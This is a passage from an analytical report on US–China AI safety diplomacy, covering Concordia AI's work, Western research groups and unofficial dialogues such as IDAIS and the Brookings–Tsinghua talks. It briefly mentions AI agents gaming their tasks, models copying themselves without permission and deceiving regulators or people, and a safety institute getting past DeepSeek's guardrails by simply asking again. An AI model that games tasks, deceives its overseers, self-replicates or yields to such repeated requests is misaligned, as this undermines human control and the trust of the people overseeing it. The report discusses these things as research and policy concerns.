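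The visitors learned less about policy. Some meetings were formal, and the writer had little chance to ask how closely the CAC supervised the laboratories. The best answer came in a late-night conversation, when someone claimed that the CAC was mostly leaving the industry alone for now. That is one person's opinion, and companies may not know what officials are planning. In July, laboratory leaders told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing models openly. That same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering export controls on advanced models.

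The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had the opposite experience. On its first trip to China since 2019, it met officials and think tank experts but not the companies, according to Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*. Its vice chair called the missing company meetings "itself a data point". World Journal's *美國會鷹派代表團隔7年訪中吃閉門羹 科技巨頭集體拒見* ("Hawkish US delegation finds doors closed in China") lists Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that declined. The newspaper took its account from a Chinese website that cited the South China Morning Post, so the list deserves some caution. If it is right, DeepSeek and Alibaba met the other group but refused the commission, so the choice of companies to approach doesn't fully explain the difference.

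David Zhang, an analyst at Trivium China, gives the most convincing explanation. He thinks the companies feared that the commission would quote them out of context in its annual report and help justify new sanctions. The commission also has no authority to relax export controls, so the companies had little to gain from a meeting. They had some reason to worry, because the commission's 2025 report had urged Washington to tighten technology export controls, as Wang (2026) points out in *The Uninvited Inspectors*, a commentary on a Chinese state news site.

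Timing may have mattered too, because the delegation arrived as the US was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. But general hostility to American politicians can't be the whole explanation, because CSIS's *The Decline of China and Taiwan Codels* notes that Senator Steve Daines visited technology companies in Hangzhou and Guangzhou about a month after the commission's trip. Unlike the commission, a senator can vote on export controls, so a company could hope to gain from impressing one.

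It is also possible that Beijing told the companies to refuse. Razdan cites analysts who saw the refusals as a sign that Beijing was becoming more selective in its AI diplomacy. Government officials met the delegation, so the government did not boycott the commission, but it could still have advised companies to stay away. Zhang's explanation doesn't require such an instruction, and there seems to be no public evidence of one.

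AI risk organizations could be in either position. A researcher who can discuss how to keep agents from hacking websites has knowledge that Chinese engineers want, and may well get a meeting. But if the researcher's employer also campaigns for tighter controls on chip sales to China, the same companies have a reason to treat the visit as they treated the commission's.

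## Concordia AI and other organizations that link the two sides

Concordia AI gets meetings in China more easily than a visiting delegation. It is based in Beijing, belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, and hosted its own forum at WAIC in 2025 and 2026. Its leaders also have ties to Western institutions. Brian Tse is affiliated with GovAI, and Kwan Yee Ng with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety. According to the Oxford initiative, Ng worked at Peking University with Wang Jisi, a prominent scholar of international relations.

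It is less clear what kind of organization Concordia is. Carnegie Council introduced it in 2024 as independent, which probably means that it is not part of a government, university or AI company. *Brian Tse* (2025), from the Singapore government conference SCAI, calls it a social enterprise, while *Brian Tse*, from the Bush China Foundation, which promotes US–China relations, calls it a startup. In October 2023 it was called Concordia Consulting, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The old name and the term "social enterprise" both suggest that it sells some services, but none of these descriptions gives its income or names a funder.

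Concordia AI is a small organization. It had eight full-time equivalents in the 2025 tally of AI safety organizations, and in spring 2026 it announced that seven more people would join over the following months. Early in 2025, a summit in Paris and some other research delayed its newsletter, and *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) had to cover three months of news.

### The annual report

Concordia's largest publication is *State of AI Safety in China*, which first appeared in October 2023 and ran to about 160 pages. Tse shared it with other participants at the Bletchley summit. Concordia then briefed more than a dozen organizations on it, including Brookings, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute.

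One of the report's main measures is the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. For the spring 2024 edition, Concordia counted papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and found nearly 15 a month over the latest six months, up from 6 a month over the previous seven. The 2025 edition put the figure at 26 a month, up from 11 a year earlier, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025) ("China goes beyond words: AI safety papers surge and research groups triple"). The earlier figure of 11 is close to the 2024 edition's average of about 10 a month over all 13 months.

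The number of papers did grow, but Concordia counts a broad range of them, including papers on watermarks and deepfake detection as well as biological weapons and AI systems that seek power. Chinese researchers were also publishing more about AI in general, so safety's share of all AI papers would be a better measure of their priorities than the number of safety papers. The count of leading research groups depends even more on definitions. It fell from 13 to 11 between the first two editions because Concordia had raised the minimum to three relevant papers in a year.

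Of 13 leading Chinese developers in the 2025 edition, nine had published technical reports, but only three had published specific results of safety tests. None had published results on chemical and biological weapons or on loss of control. China had issued as many national AI standards in the first half of 2025 as in the previous three years, but most dealt with immediate problems such as filtering content.

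Concordia released the 2026 edition on 14 July, three days before WAIC opened, with an interactive website.

### The newsletter, the risk monitor and the forum

By autumn 2026 Concordia was sending out a brief roughly every two weeks through its *AI Safety in China*, for readers who need more recent news than the annual report provides. Subjects in October included new Chinese export controls on AI, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's attempts to stop its agents from gaming their tasks. TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, and Concordia had a brief on it out by 23 September, the day before Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were due to meet.

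Concordia AI's newsletter has continued to publish inconvenient findings. *AI Safety in China #26*, from spring 2026, reported that CAICT had added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, but that the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the expanded benchmark. In the same issue, Concordia judged that the two Chinese members of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI were mainly interested in applying AI and building capacity.

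Concordia also tests models itself, on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July. In August it said that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

The rise does not necessarily mean that developers had become careless, because a more capable model can do more harm even if its safeguards are just as good. The new figures also came with a new version of the platform, and if Concordia changed the tests or the scoring, that could explain part of the rise. The fairest comparison would be between older and newer models that took the same tests.

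At WAIC, Concordia mostly brings people together. Its 2026 forum covered models that anyone can download, self-improving AI, and global governance. The speakers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the American scholar Alondra Nelson and Amandeep Singh Gill of the United Nations, along with Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### The autumn 2026 visit to the United States

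Concordia presented its findings in the United States in autumn 2026. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a Politico report of 18 November on the trip. In October, a delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and took part in an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and events around the UN General Assembly. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

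Tse and Ng said the talks were about Chinese AI research, safety concerns, and whether countries could coordinate to slow development of more powerful systems. According to Ng, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

Concordia is well placed to answer the question about companies and researchers because it has spent years collecting their papers, statements and test results. It can report what Chinese officials have said about a slowdown, and perhaps what advisers say in private, but only the government can decide on one. In September the foreign ministry had publicly criticized American executives' calls for a slowdown, so the researchers had reason to ask whether an American commitment would change anything.

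The visit shows that staff at a leading American developer wanted to hear from Concordia. The account of what people discussed comes from Tse and Ng, and there is no sign yet that OpenAI did anything differently afterwards. The political climate was also poor. That November, the United States and nine allies signed an agreement to secure the AI supply chain against China, and the Trump administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

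### What a Beijing organization can and cannot do

Zhou Bowen chairs the TC260 working group that Concordia belongs to and has spoken at Concordia's forum. Concordia deals with him in the ordinary course of its work, whereas a researcher in London could write to him but might not get a reply. At the working group's first meeting, Zhou called for members to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognize each other's test results. Members can follow up on such remarks when the group drafts its standards, but a foreign institute would usually have to wait for the published draft.

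Concordia is also more credible to a Chinese audience. If an American group tells a Chinese company to test its models for biological risks, the company may suspect the group of trying to slow it down. Such suspicion is common. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a slowdown in September, China Daily accused American executives of trying to preserve US dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Advice from a Beijing-based group is harder to dismiss this way, though Concordia's foreign ties could still count against it.

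In return, Concordia has to accept constraints from the Chinese state. Alex Colville argued in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that the Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists. Colville, who has since moved to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), gives a recent example in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. The Chinese developer Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that its model had identified, and claimed to include only those already public. It later took the list down and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

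Even experts who speak bluntly may have to use the official vocabulary. In January 2026 Zeng Yi told People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, that current safety methods would probably not work on superintelligent AI and that countries should slow the race to build it. He recommended Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative as the way to do so. Colville (2026), in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*, takes this as a sign that Zeng follows the Party's international strategy. People's Daily may also have been unwilling to print such a warning without that recommendation. A foreign reader can't tell from the interview what Zeng would propose if he could choose freely.

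Concordia's 2024 report left out autonomous weapons to concentrate on non-military risks. Many Western AI safety groups do the same, and there is no evidence that Concordia did so under pressure. But readers who rely on Concordia will learn little about the Chinese military's use of AI and will need other sources for it.

The limits would matter most after a serious accident, when foreigners would most want Concordia's help and Concordia might be unable to give it. The summary of *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, a Trivium China Podcast episode with Kendra Schaefer, suggests, based on China's handling of COVID-19, that Beijing would close itself off after a major AI incident rather than share what had happened.

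A foreign organization is freer to criticize. IAPS can recommend controls on chip exports, and Colville can write about how Chinese models handle questions about Uyghurs. Neither is likely to get a seat on a Chinese standards committee. Some of these differences could be useful if the organizations shared what they knew, because a foreign organization could publish awkward conclusions drawn from the answers another got in Beijing.

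### Whether Concordia's picture is accurate

Concordia's claim that China takes AI risk more seriously than many Westerners think is worth checking against sources that have no stake in it.

The claim holds for official documents. In the September 2026 framework, Chinese standards officials warned of a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" and wrote that AI might develop in ways that humans could not anticipate or control. The Straits Times reported this without Concordia's help, in the same article that reported the state media attacks on Amodei.

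An outside review of Chinese companies found few published safety results, similar to what Concordia had described a year earlier. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had results at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. Companies may have run tests in private, and the report included no comparable figures for American developers.

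The results on safeguards are harder to compare. According to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, Britain's AI Security Institute could get around DeepSeek's cybersecurity guardrails just by asking again. Two months earlier, Concordia had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving. Both findings can be true, because safeguards can improve and still be weak.

The more important disagreement is about priorities. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, argues that existential risk is not central to Chinese AI policy or to the culture of Chinese technology companies. He explains in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese developers have limited computing power and so believe runaway self-improvement is a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree. They worry more about deepfakes of leaders, emotional dependence on chatbots, and unrest that could threaten the Party. But Chan sees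 limited signs that Beijing has begun to take large-scale threats more seriously, especially in cybersecurity.

Concordia has published evidence for Chan's view, including CAICT's medium-low ranking for loss of control. Concordia and Chan differ mostly in what they choose to write about. A newsletter on AI safety covers documents that mention AI safety, so a subscriber who reads it every two weeks could easily overestimate how often Chinese officials discuss the subject. Concordia could correct this by randomly sampling Chinese AI policy documents and reporting how many mention catastrophic risks.

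Agreement from the Western groups closest to Concordia is weaker evidence because they share people and projects with it. SemiAnalysis, Chan and Colville are better checks, but none of them seems to have gone through Concordia's database of papers or repeated its model tests, so the evidence for those parts of its work still comes mainly from Concordia itself.

### The Western groups

The Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative, IAPS, the two Oxford groups and GovAI produce or support research on Chinese AI, but they do quite different things.

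| Organization | Example of its work on China | Where the information comes from | Direct access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Annual report, briefs, model tests | Chinese documents, its own tests and meetings | TC260 working group, WAIC forum |
| Carnegie's China AI Initiative | Study of CnAISDA | Dozens of interviews | Co-hosted a workshop with Tsinghua |
| IAPS | Guide to counterparts of foreign safety institutes | Open sources | Staff worked on the CnAISDA study |
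| Oxford groups | Affiliates' research on topics for US–China dialogue | Mostly policy and company documents | Co-hosted the same workshop |
| GovAI | Former fellows who now work on China | Varies | Through affiliates such as Tse |

Carnegie has the best combination of access and freedom. Singer and colleagues could interview people in China about CnAISDA and then publish doubts about its influence, which a Chinese member of the network might have hesitated to do. IAPS has learned a lot without interviews. It systematically reviewed open sources for its guide to Chinese counterparts of safety institutes, and the guide already included most of CnAISDA's members when China announced the network in 2025.

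China is only part of IAPS's work. It had more than 40 media features in 2025, on subjects including export controls, international governance and AI agents. GovAI's scope is broader still, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes research on topics that include the economic effects of AI. GovAI contributes to China work mainly by training people such as Fynn Heide and Kristy Loke, who both spent time there.

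Funding is harder to compare than output. GovAI thanks donors for making its work possible, and the others presumably rely on grants or gifts too, but judging how secure they are would require a list of each organization's funders. If several of the five depend on the same grant-maker, a change in its strategy could damage most of the field's China work at once.

### How much depends on a few people

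Organizations that share people can also be less separate than they look. In early 2026 Concordia co-hosted a workshop on AI crises alongside the Munich Security Conference. The other hosts were two Tsinghua institutes, Carnegie, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Oxford China Policy Lab. Scott Singer has ties to all three Western hosts. He co-directs Carnegie's China AI Initiative, according to Carnegie's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both Singer and Ng as contributors.

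Concordia's newsletter depends on very few writers. Eight of its 12 latest posts at the end of October 2026 had bylines, with Gabriel Wagner named on all eight and Erik Lindblad on five. Wagner also helped compile the China and AI reading list that many newcomers start with, so his judgment of what matters reaches readers through both the newsletter and the list.

The critics are in the same position. Colville wrote a newsletter on Chinese AI for the China Media Project for two years, then started a new one at ASPI in July 2026. When one person changes jobs, an institution that readers relied on may stop covering the subject.

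If Concordia closed, its readers could still read other newsletters. China AI Bulletin covers new models, safety papers and governance, ChinAI translates some of the same CAICT documents, and ASPI works from Chinese primary sources. These sources would probably miss some of what Concordia covers, especially on standards. Someone else could continue the paper count, because Concordia published its dataset and method for the 2024 edition, but someone would have to pay for the work.

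Concordia's place in TC260's working group and its forum at WAIC would be much harder to replace. Some of the trust is in Tse and Ng personally, and if Concordia ran out of money, they could keep their contacts at a new employer. But if the Chinese authorities forced it to close, those contacts might no longer want to meet them.

The other organizations would leave smaller gaps if they closed. Without Carnegie's initiative, there would be fewer studies based on interviews in China. Without IAPS, three of the twelve specialists counted earlier would need new jobs, which they could probably find. GovAI's closure would barely affect current research on China, but new specialists would have one fewer place to start.

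A Western organization that relies on Concordia for introductions could protect itself a little by sending two people to each meeting. The second person would know whom to call if Tse, Ng or the first colleague left. The added cost is little more than a plane ticket, although some Chinese contacts may speak less freely with another stranger present.

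## How unofficial dialogues on AI are run

The conveners of an unofficial dialogue decide almost everything about it, including whether a participant may bring a colleague. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a report from IAPS, contains the fullest advice for conveners. It concerns meetings where technical experts from China, the United States and perhaps other countries discuss catastrophic risks from AI.

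Few such meetings had taken place by then, so Guest and colleagues drew on three precedents. The Pugwash Conferences brought Soviet and Western scientists together from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. The Asilomar Conference of 1975 wrote safety guidelines for research that combined DNA from different organisms. The third is a series of AI ethics workshops, held since 2019, for participants from Eastern and Western countries. Guest and colleagues also used two handbooks by experienced organizers of Track II talks and their own judgment.

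They acknowledge the weaknesses of this evidence. The handbooks are mostly about violent conflicts. China had little part in Pugwash, and only 12 of the 139 people at Asilomar came from countries that weren't allied with the United States. Nobody seems to have compared dialogues that follow the advice with dialogues that don't, so the advice is best read as the experience of practitioners. One author, Fynn Heide, was also the press contact for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety that same month and now directs the organization that runs the dialogues.

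### From the invitation to the report back

A dialogue between two countries often has a convener in each, which can vouch for the meeting to people in its own country who would be wary of a foreign invitation. Brookings, for example, works with CISS at Tsinghua. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth meeting of their dialogue in Beijing in October 2025, according to the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025).

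Who funds a dialogue affects how outsiders see it. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered biased towards communism. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend foundations with no strong ties to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish position on the other country. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. The Berggruen Institute also helped host one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so a change in its priorities could affect two of the best-known dialogues.

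Choosing participants also involves trade-offs. Good participants keep to the rules, are willing to look beyond official positions, and have connections to the organizations that the organizers hope to influence. Inviting people from third countries can make a meeting feel less like a contest between China and the United States. But the ten countries that produce the most AI research are China, the United States, India and seven clear US allies, so a broader invitation list could easily leave the Chinese participants more outnumbered.

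Most conveners promise some confidentiality. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Guest and colleagues are less sure about keeping participants' names secret. Secrecy protects people from political attacks at home but makes any joint statement less impressive. Guest and colleagues also doubt that organizers could or should hide the names from governments, and they suggest naming only some participants. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations keeps discussions off the record but publishes a consensus text with a list of both delegations. The main organizer of the Asilomar meeting invited journalists, and later thought their presence had stopped people from seeing the meeting as a secretive group of scientists imposing its conclusions on everyone else.

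The place should be easy to reach, comfortable and neutral. Singapore and Switzerland have fairly good relations with the two countries. Visa problems can limit who comes, and they kept some scientists away from Pugwash. Shared meals and excursions help, because people who have talked informally find it easier to trust each other in the meeting.

During the meeting, a facilitator tries to keep people from talking past each other. One of the handbooks describes a group in which each side thought its own politics were messy and the other side's were orderly, so each waited for the other to act first. The talks made progress again once the facilitator pointed this out. If a large group gets stuck, a smaller one whose members have something in common may do better, and the handbook gives the example of a working group of Indian and Pakistani submariners.

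After a dialogue, participants report to their own organizations and sometimes to officials. Guest and colleagues expect most of a dialogue's influence to come from these private conversations, but they also see a use for a public statement. American and Chinese developers may each avoid a burdensome precaution because they assume the other side would never take it. A statement signed by experts from both countries gives them reason to doubt that assumption.

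### Choosing what to talk about

Two sides that haven't agreed on an agenda can waste a meeting. Ryan Hass of Brookings called the official US–China talks on AI in May 2024 "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different ideas of what they would discuss and achieve.

Guest and colleagues drew their suggested topics from proposals that were already popular among AI governance researchers, such as licenses for the largest training runs, safety tests before release, and registers of large computing clusters. They also cite a survey of 51 experts on what leading AI companies should do, in which 98% of respondents agreed with each of the five most popular measures. The respondents all seem to have been Western, so a dialogue could start by asking whether Chinese experts agree.

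In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead looked for topics in existing Chinese and American documents. They collected 44 in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The government documents came from an online policy database and Concordia AI's 2023 report, and the rest were mostly company white papers and technical reports. Bilingual researchers read the documents line by line and labeled 430 passages by the risk or governance approach they discussed. Two authors then separately graded how much the countries agreed on each subject and resolved their differences by discussion. "Strong" meant that nearly all the passages agreed, "moderate" that they agreed in part but with important differences, and "weak" that they mostly differed.

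| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Safety tests; simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
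| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot projects |

Agreement is strongest on points that hardly anyone would dispute, such as the need for AI systems to work reliably. Overlap is only moderate on "dangerous capabilities", which covers the subjects that matter most to catastrophic-risk organizations. In American documents, the test is whether AI would make a chemical or biological weapon easier to build than it already is. CAICT's safety benchmark included hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. Participants in a dialogue could therefore agree that companies should test for chemical risks without noticing that the two sides mean different tests.

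The comparison is also uneven. Companies supplied 48% of the Chinese passages but only 12% of the American ones, while the American executive branch supplied 85% of the American passages. Much of the comparison is therefore between Chinese companies and the Biden administration, whose main executive order on AI Donald Trump has since revoked. Taking documents from a report about AI safety may have made safety seem more prominent in Chinese policy than it is.

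The paper acknowledges that agreement on a subject doesn't make it the most valuable one to discuss. Talks might achieve more where the two sides misunderstand each other. Saad Siddiqui's employer, the Safe AI Forum, also benefits from evidence that the two sides have something to discuss.

Siddiqui and colleagues assign different subjects to different forums. Governments would be mainly responsible for tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep those capabilities from terrorists and other non-state groups. Standards bodies would discuss reliability, and industry groups would discuss how to label AI-generated content. Track II dialogues would discuss newer ideas, such as stricter rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Scientists could discuss using AI to test other AI systems.

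An article in China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, disagrees about military subjects. It predicts that the most productive talks on AI and military security will remain unofficial and focus on practice, because a treaty is unlikely soon and parallel promises by the two governments would be hard to verify. It describes simulations as especially valuable. The two approaches are compatible if unofficial groups work out the details before governments negotiate, and the record of the military dialogues suggests that these groups can at least begin that work.

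### Brookings and Tsinghua

Guest and colleagues advise against spending much time on military uses of AI, because discussing national security encourages people to think about winning. The dialogue between Brookings and CISS has been about national security from the start. Its conveners are trying to prevent a war that neither government wants, whereas Guest and colleagues were mainly concerned with AI systems that escape their developers' control.

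In its first years, the dialogue took place in neutral countries with little publicity. Hass and Colin Kahl described the results for Brookings in April 2024. The experts on both sides had agreed that weapons using AI should comply with international law, including the rules requiring soldiers to distinguish civilians from military targets and avoid disproportionate civilian harm. They also agreed that such weapons need appropriate human oversight, and that a human must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

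These understandings are statements by private experts and leave a lot open. Two armies could both accept "appropriate" oversight and mean very different things by it. The dialogue's glossary addresses this problem more directly. In Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed its first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". They set the two governments' published definitions side by side rather than negotiating a vague definition that suited everyone. This is useful even where the governments disagree, because negotiators can see what the other side means by a term before accepting a sentence that contains it.

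By 2026 the dialogue had become more public. That summer R. David Edelman and Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, jointly described its work at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Edelman told Brookings that the two sides had kept talking out of mutual interest, not mutual trust. He said Chinese participants were also worried about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, so the agenda may be moving closer to the concerns of the AI risk field.

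Hass described progress as very uneven, with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden advances. If he is right, a funder who judged the dialogue by a single meeting could easily end it too early. But the conveners of any dialogue that achieves nothing can ask for patience on the same grounds. Conveners could make their case easier to check by saying in advance what they hope to produce within, say, three years.

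### Thailand, May 2024

Around the time of the official talks in Geneva in May 2024, American and Chinese experts met unofficially in Thailand to discuss military AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* is based on interviews with Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and another American participant, a former senior official who asked for anonymity. The article doesn't name the conveners. The series seems to be separate from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, since the members of the Thailand group first considered AI as a subject in about 2018.

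According to the anonymous participant, the Chinese side at first preferred to talk about broad principles. The Americans wanted to show that principles would not be enough in a crisis, so the group acted out scenarios between two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. In one, an algorithm's mistake causes one country's weapon to hit the other's aircraft and kill the pilot. The country responsible says it was an accident, but nobody believes it. To be believed, it would have needed safety standards and some openness about its testing long before the accident.

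The group then spent some time discussing terminology. Shanahan recalled that the two sides had been misunderstanding each other about lethal autonomous weapons, and realized how much their definitions differed only when each side wrote its own down. For example, where the Americans said "system", the Chinese might use a word that translates as "platform".

By 2024 the participants had moved on to standards for testing and evaluating military AI, and the Americans hoped to finish them in Thailand. One part covered accident investigations. Neither country is likely to let the other inspect its wrecked tank or ship, so each would need some other reason to believe that its rival had found and fixed the cause before using the weapon again. The next planned subject was the use of generative AI to develop chemical and biological weapons.

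Both interviews took place before the meeting, so they describe what the Americans wanted, not what the group agreed. They also give only the American side. The remark that the scenarios had been "a big eye-opener for the Chinese" came from an American, and the Chinese participants might describe the lesson differently.

The account does show how the American side reports back. Before leaving, the team met Pentagon officials responsible for policy and emerging technology, and it planned to meet them again afterwards. Former officials can also meet old colleagues and, as the anonymous participant put it, "basically debrief over a beer". He or she hoped the Chinese participants did something similar.

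The discussions were not always friendly. During one on acceptable error rates, someone whom the American described as a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75%. The Americans were shocked at a one-in-four chance of an accident, and the man who had proposed it asked whether that meant one dead American. He may have been joking. The exchange would have done far more damage in an official negotiation, because each government might have had to respond.

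Unofficial contacts continued in the summer of 2026, including the Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing in August. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), which relays a report by China's state broadcaster, dates the start of the dialogue series to 2023 and lists Chinese local authorities among the participants. The Financial Times also reported separate informal talks that summer.

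### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the closest match to the meetings the IAPS report describes. They focus on extreme risks and end with a public statement. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* names four founders: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

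FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) reports that FAR.AI organized the first meeting jointly with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private discussions near Oxford. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places this meeting at Bletchley Park, probably through confusion with the government summit held there a few days later. The Safe AI Forum has since taken over the series. It held the Venice meeting with the Berggruen Institute and the Shanghai meeting with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Yao.

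| Meeting | What the participants agreed | Some of the people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Countries should coordinate AI safety research and governance | Yao signed |
| Beijing, 2024 | "Red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators | Yao and Hinton signed, as did some people from companies |
| Venice, 2024 | Three proposals for enforcing the red lines, starting with preparation for emergencies | Yao and Hinton signed; Bengio, Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield took part |
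| Shanghai, July 2025 | Countries should cooperate urgently to keep advanced AI under human control | Yao and Hinton took part |
| London, 2026 | A declaration on losing control of increasingly autonomous AI | Experts from Tsinghua signed |

The first three statements became increasingly specific. The Oxford statement called for coordination, the Beijing statement specified which behavior to prevent, and *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* reports that the Venice meeting spent three days on how to prevent it. The Shanghai meeting focused on AI systems that deceive people, according to International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, but its main demand was again for cooperation. This may be because scientists can define red lines themselves but need governments and companies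 to enforce them.

The signatures from companies in Beijing are notable because, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out, few leaders of Chinese AI companies had said publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe. But a signature is a weak commitment, and the companies would show a stronger one by later testing their models for the forbidden behavior and publishing the results, which few Chinese developers have done.

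IDAIS does less than the military dialogues to protect its participants. It publishes its statements with the signatories' names, and it has met twice in China and twice in Britain, a close US ally. This makes sense for scientists whose influence depends on their reputations, but a retired general discussing weapons tests might well refuse to take part on those terms.

### The critics and the conveners

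A common complaint about these dialogues is that their participants come from too few fields. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, write that most participants in Track II dialogues on AI come from foreign policy or the military, and few from science or industry. They think this makes the talks too narrow, and that scientists would keep them on solvable technical problems. Sun Chenghao works at CISS, which convenes such dialogues, so this criticism comes partly from an organizer. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) similarly argues that talks between scientists can make AI safety less political.

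Xu and Sun give no count of participants. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, make the same complaint, but their source is Xu and Sun, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Camp and Bachman work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and recommend that Sandia help run future dialogues. They also cite Concordia AI, which counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between 2022 and spring 2024. Only two of these focused on the safety of the most advanced models, which supports the view that technical safety had received little attention.

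IDAIS is a partial answer, since its participants are mostly scientists. Companies take part in some dialogues too. Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute, for example, was a guest on *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a Tsinghua CISS podcast episode with people who have experience of Track II. But scientists don't necessarily make a discussion calmer. Xu and Sun expect academics to avoid alarm about existential risk, whereas the scientists at IDAIS have repeatedly warned of it. Few scientists have old colleagues at the Pentagon, so a dialogue about weapons needs some former officials as well as scientists.

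Critics also say the same people keep meeting. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the series' list of participants, shows that Yao signed each of the first three statements. Hinton signed two of them and then went to Shanghai. Edelman and Hass have been in the Brookings dialogue for seven years. Familiar participants may agree more and more with each other while people outside the dialogues remain unconvinced. Governments also learn less from each further statement by the same scientists than they did from the first.

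Guest and colleagues see advantages in inviting the same people again, because they know the rules and trust each other more. Newcomers, they add, bring new relationships and expertise, and the right balance depends on the dialogue. This is reasonable, but almost any guest list would fit this advice. A convener could keep a core group and give a third of the seats to new people each time, preferably younger people who will still be working when the current participants have retired.

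A more serious objection is that the Chinese participants can't speak freely. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government than the Americans do, which may limit what they can say and should affect how others interpret it. If a Tsinghua professor agrees to a sentence about nuclear weapons, foreign participants often can't tell whether it reflects a private opinion or a position the foreign ministry has already approved.

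The conveners' best reply is that ties to the government are also a reason to hold the talks. Soviet scientists at Pugwash were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs, and historians still give the conferences some credit for reducing nuclear risk. Shanahan's anonymous colleague told DefenseScoop that someone at every meeting was probably there to collect information on the Americans. The colleague didn't mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing and an intelligence report would get it there faster. That argument applies only to messages the Americans mean to send, and the risk of intelligence collection is a good reason for rules against sharing technical secrets.

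The reply is weaker on what the Americans can learn. A participant who repeats official policy tells them little that a good translator couldn't. The glossary and the scenarios partly solve this problem, because they show how Chinese experts reason about a definition or an accident without requiring anyone to criticize the government. The American participants aren't entirely independent either, since the Thailand group consulted the Pentagon before it left.

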